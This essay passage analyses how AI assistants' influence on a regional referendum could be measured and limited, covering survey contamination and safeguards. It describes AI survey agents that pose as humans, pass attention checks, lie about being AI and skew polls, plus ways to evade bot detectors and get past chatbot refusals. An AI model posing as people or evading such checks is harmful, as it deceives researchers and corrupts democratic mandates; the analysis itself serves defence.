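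If an AI assistant becomes available in some districts before others, anyone can compare the official election results without relying on surveys. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used the uneven spread of Fox News through American cable networks in this way. Using data from thousands of towns, they estimated that the channel gained Republicans 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns that received it.

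Suppose the region has 40 districts and introduces the assistant in 20 of them, chosen by lot. If the Yes share already varies between districts by a standard deviation of 5 points, the comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 4.5 points or more, but the vendor needs only 4. If there had been an earlier vote on the same question, and the change between the two votes varied by only 2 points, the comparison could detect an effect of about 1.8 points. But people carry an assistant across district lines on their phones, and vendors normally launch everywhere at once.

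Researchers could also pay volunteers to avoid AI sources for six weeks and compare them with people who carry on as usual. This needs no data from any company, but it depends on the volunteers keeping to the agreement. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24 percent of crowd workers used language models after researchers had asked them not to. If 24 percent of the volunteers also broke the agreement, the measured difference would shrink by about a quarter, and the study would need about 24,500 people in each group instead of 14,100. A citizens' panel is easier to supervise, since its members can hand in their phones for a weekend, but they arrive with opinions they formed earlier.

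### Surveys that AI systems can answer

Because ballots are secret, most of these tests rely on asking people what they think. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete online surveys by itself. The agent is given a persona with an age, income, education and home state. It remembers its earlier answers and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to catch careless respondents. When asked to do things that few people can, such as writing FORTRAN code or quoting the Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7 percent of the time.

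After a one-sentence instruction to favour a party, the agent changed its answers on candidates almost completely but still claimed to support the same party as before. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such answers would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The region's race is less close, so a poll of 1,600 with 46 percent in favour would need 129 added false Yes answers to show a majority.

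AI-generated survey answers would cost very little. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, each of which completed a survey 40 times. Three ran entirely on freely downloadable software and cost nothing per survey except electricity. The commercial ones cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. At 4 cents each, 129 answers would cost about $5.

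No single check caught all nine agents, and Cloudflare, a widely used service for spotting automated traffic, caught none. But the published failure rates show that three checks together would have caught every run: Google's reCAPTCHA score, a log of attempts to paste text, and an instruction on the page that people can't see. However, the researchers had not tuned the agents to evade these checks, and someone who knew the list could try to get around each one.

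Two studies of written answers seem to disagree because they measured different things. Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. They measured how far each agent's answers lay from the human average, and a group can differ clearly on average even when nobody can be sure about one member of it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors performed closer to chance when agents imitated a whole respondent. Combining traces of behaviour worked better, though prompting could remove any one trace.

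In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Westwood's agent, which had instructions to respond like a person, claimed to be human every time he asked. Honesty by default protects a survey from people who have an agent fill it in for them, but not from an operator that tells its agents to pose as people in order to fake a majority.

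Researchers disagree about how many such agents already answer surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents and found suspected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Amazon's MTurk and in at most 1 percent elsewhere. Even the MTurk cases looked more like older kinds of bots than AI agents. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.

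Some of the people who failed may have been careless or using a chatbot for help, so the higher figures probably overstate the number of agents. The lower figures are hard to check independently. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the survey company Prolific funded Gordon's study and built its detector, which outsiders can't examine. The detector made no mistakes on 124 human responses, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of about 2 percent.

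Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where firms track identities, devices and answers over time. Two of the five writers disclose that they have worked for or advised Prolific. The objection still seems right for the better panels, and Westwood himself thinks polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune. Open online polls are exposed and hard to clean up. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew test of three screening methods on 11,114 respondents. Matching people to the voter register increased error because it removed genuine respondents.

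Official consultations have the same problem. In October 2023 a UK consultation on smoking and vaping received 118,756 responses, and officials discarded 90,835 of them as machine-made, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Of the remaining responses, 79.6 percent supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted the discarded responses, support would have been about 19 percent. Officials noticed that the discarded responses came from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. An operator with a current language model and a little care would avoid both of these signs.

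Address-based recruitment keeps bots out of a survey, but the people recruited can still submit answers written by AI. In a 2024 sample that Westwood cites, 34.3 percent of respondents admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that when AI shapes the thinking behind a response and not only its wording, the data still look human but carry the model's distortions. A voter who repeats what the vendor's assistant told her is still giving her own opinion, so no detector should remove her from the sample.

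### What saturation removes

When almost all voters get political information through AI, researchers lose their comparison group. Suppose 95 percent of the region's 100,000 voters do. The other 5,000 include people without smartphones and people who refuse to use AI because they distrust it. This group would lean against an AI administrator anyway, so comparing it with everyone else would exaggerate AI's effect.

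Random assignment removes that problem, but people who use the assistant can still influence those who don't. Suppose the assistant raises support by 5 points among the 90 percent who use it, and their conversations, letters and social media posts raise it by 3 points among the 10 percent who don't. Support across the region rises by 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3, or 4.8 points, which is enough to pass the proposal. A perfectly run holdout would find only the 2-point difference between the two groups, and anyone relying on that figure would conclude that the assistant hadn't decided the vote.

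People whom the vendor's assistant turns away will ask another assistant, so the holdout compares one company's AI with another's. If both raise support by 5 points, the holdout shows no difference. Comparing assistants therefore can't detect a bias they all share, such as the bias towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found.

Researchers can still compare AI messages with one another. The control group in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also chatted with an AI system, so that design would still work when AI is in most political communication. It can measure the added effect of one persuasive conversation, but not the effect of what people had already absorbed.

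When AI is in most political communication, the test of whether the vote matches the counterfactual mandate can't be carried out. If the proposal passes with 53 percent, the test requires an estimate of support in a region without the assistant, and no such region exists. A poll from before the assistant's launch would show what people thought before they knew anything about the proposal, and comparing it with the vote would mix the assistant's effect with everything else that happened in between.

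Simulations of the missing voters are too inaccurate to check a majority of 3 points. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, which answered as "digital twins" of real panel members based on detailed profiles. Across nearly 300 questions, the results differed from those of the human panel by 12 percentage points on average. The twins put the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres at 3 percent, when it was 25 percent. The region's proposal is also a new subject related to AI, so the twins could miss badly there too. A better simulation would still contain a model's view of what people without AI would think.

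The Swiss court's looser test, whether an irregularity *possibly* changed the result, doesn't need a comparison group. But when AI is in most political communication, almost every close vote would fail this test, so it wouldn't help distinguish good mandates from bad ones.

### Safeguards that need no comparison group

Other safeguards limit AI's influence, or make the mandate depend less on it, without requiring anyone to measure that influence. Outsiders can check most of these safeguards, and each has a drawback.

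The region could fix the question and hold a first vote before the assistant can discuss the proposal. This settles the wording, the electorate and the dates before the vendor can profit from choosing them, and it creates a public baseline. The region would have to pay for an extra vote, and people would be voting on something they have hardly heard of. If support then moves from 46 to 53 percent, the baseline shows the size of the change, but some of that change may be learning. A wide gap is a reason for scrutiny but doesn't prove anything. The baseline also becomes less useful each year, because voters will have been exposed to more AI before the first vote.

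A second vote after a delay gives persuasion time to fade. If the extra support faded as fast as the effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, a Yes vote that had risen from 46 to 53 percent would fall back to about 47 percent after ten months, and the proposal would fail. If the plan is good, the delay harms patients, who wait most of a year for shorter queues. An assistant that people consult every day can also renew its effect, so the region would have to combine the delay with a limit on what the assistant may discuss.

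Expiry dates don't require evidence of wrongdoing either. The mandate ends unless voters renew it, and anyone can read the date in the contract. The vendor would probably charge more per year for a four-year contract than for a twenty-year one, since it has less time to recover its investment. Expiry also does not limit the influence the vendor gains while it runs the system.

Anyone can check a limit on the speed and length of AI replies by timing and measuring them. In Hackenburg's experiments, holding the AI systems to human speed and length reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, but around 70 percent of the effect remained, and the vendor could hold thousands of those conversations at once. Users would find the wait infuriating if the limit applied to everything they asked, but if it applied only to the referendum, somebody would have to decide which questions count. The limit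 would also give voters fewer facts, leaving out some they need.

The region could bar the assistant from discussing its own authority at all. An auditor can test this easily. If a thousand varied attempts to raise the subject all fail, the bar probably fails less than 0.3 percent of the time, or in fewer than about 24 conversations if 8,000 voters ask. The attempts would have to include the tricks that ordinary users find, like those that got NPR's reporters past the chatbots' refusals. But voters would lose the source that may know most about the system. The assistant could also still influence them indirectly, by describing the hospitals' current managers as slow and wasteful without mentioning the referendum.

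Under an equal-access rule, the assistant could still answer questions about the proposal, but a statement from the No campaign would appear beside each answer, at the same length. The campaign has to write the statement itself, because a summary by the vendor's model would let the vendor control how the opposing case is presented. The region would have to decide who counts as the opposition, and a weak or dishonest case would get as much room as a strong one. This is the only safeguard that experiments can still evaluate once AI is in most political communication, because it can be tested without a group that hasn't seen AI. Researchers can show some users both messages and others only the vendor's answer.

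A system's operator could follow all of these rules and still have produced much of the opinion behind its mandate. The rules do give the region facts that people outside the company can establish. Some of the six independence conditions offer many more such facts than others.

| Condition | Can anyone check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from the party that would hold power | With new data access | Auditors can question the assistant and see advertisements now, but private messages are in the vendor's logs and payments to others are in its accounts |
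| The same result without the influence | Not at saturation | No unexposed group remains, exposed people influence the rest, and simulated voters are too inaccurate |
| Only true, non-manipulative statements | With new data access | Auditors can check sampled answers now, but the choice of facts for each voter shows only in the logs, and people disagree about where manipulation begins |
| Many separate influences | Now, in part | Auditors can ask all the main chatbots questions with known answers and look for shared errors, but errors that nobody has exposed stay hidden |
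| No influence by anyone who gains | With new data access | Some ownership is public, but investigators need payment records to find paid endorsers |
| The public can withdraw the mandate | Now | The contract is public if the region publishes it, and the region can run its budget without the system for a week to see whether it still can |
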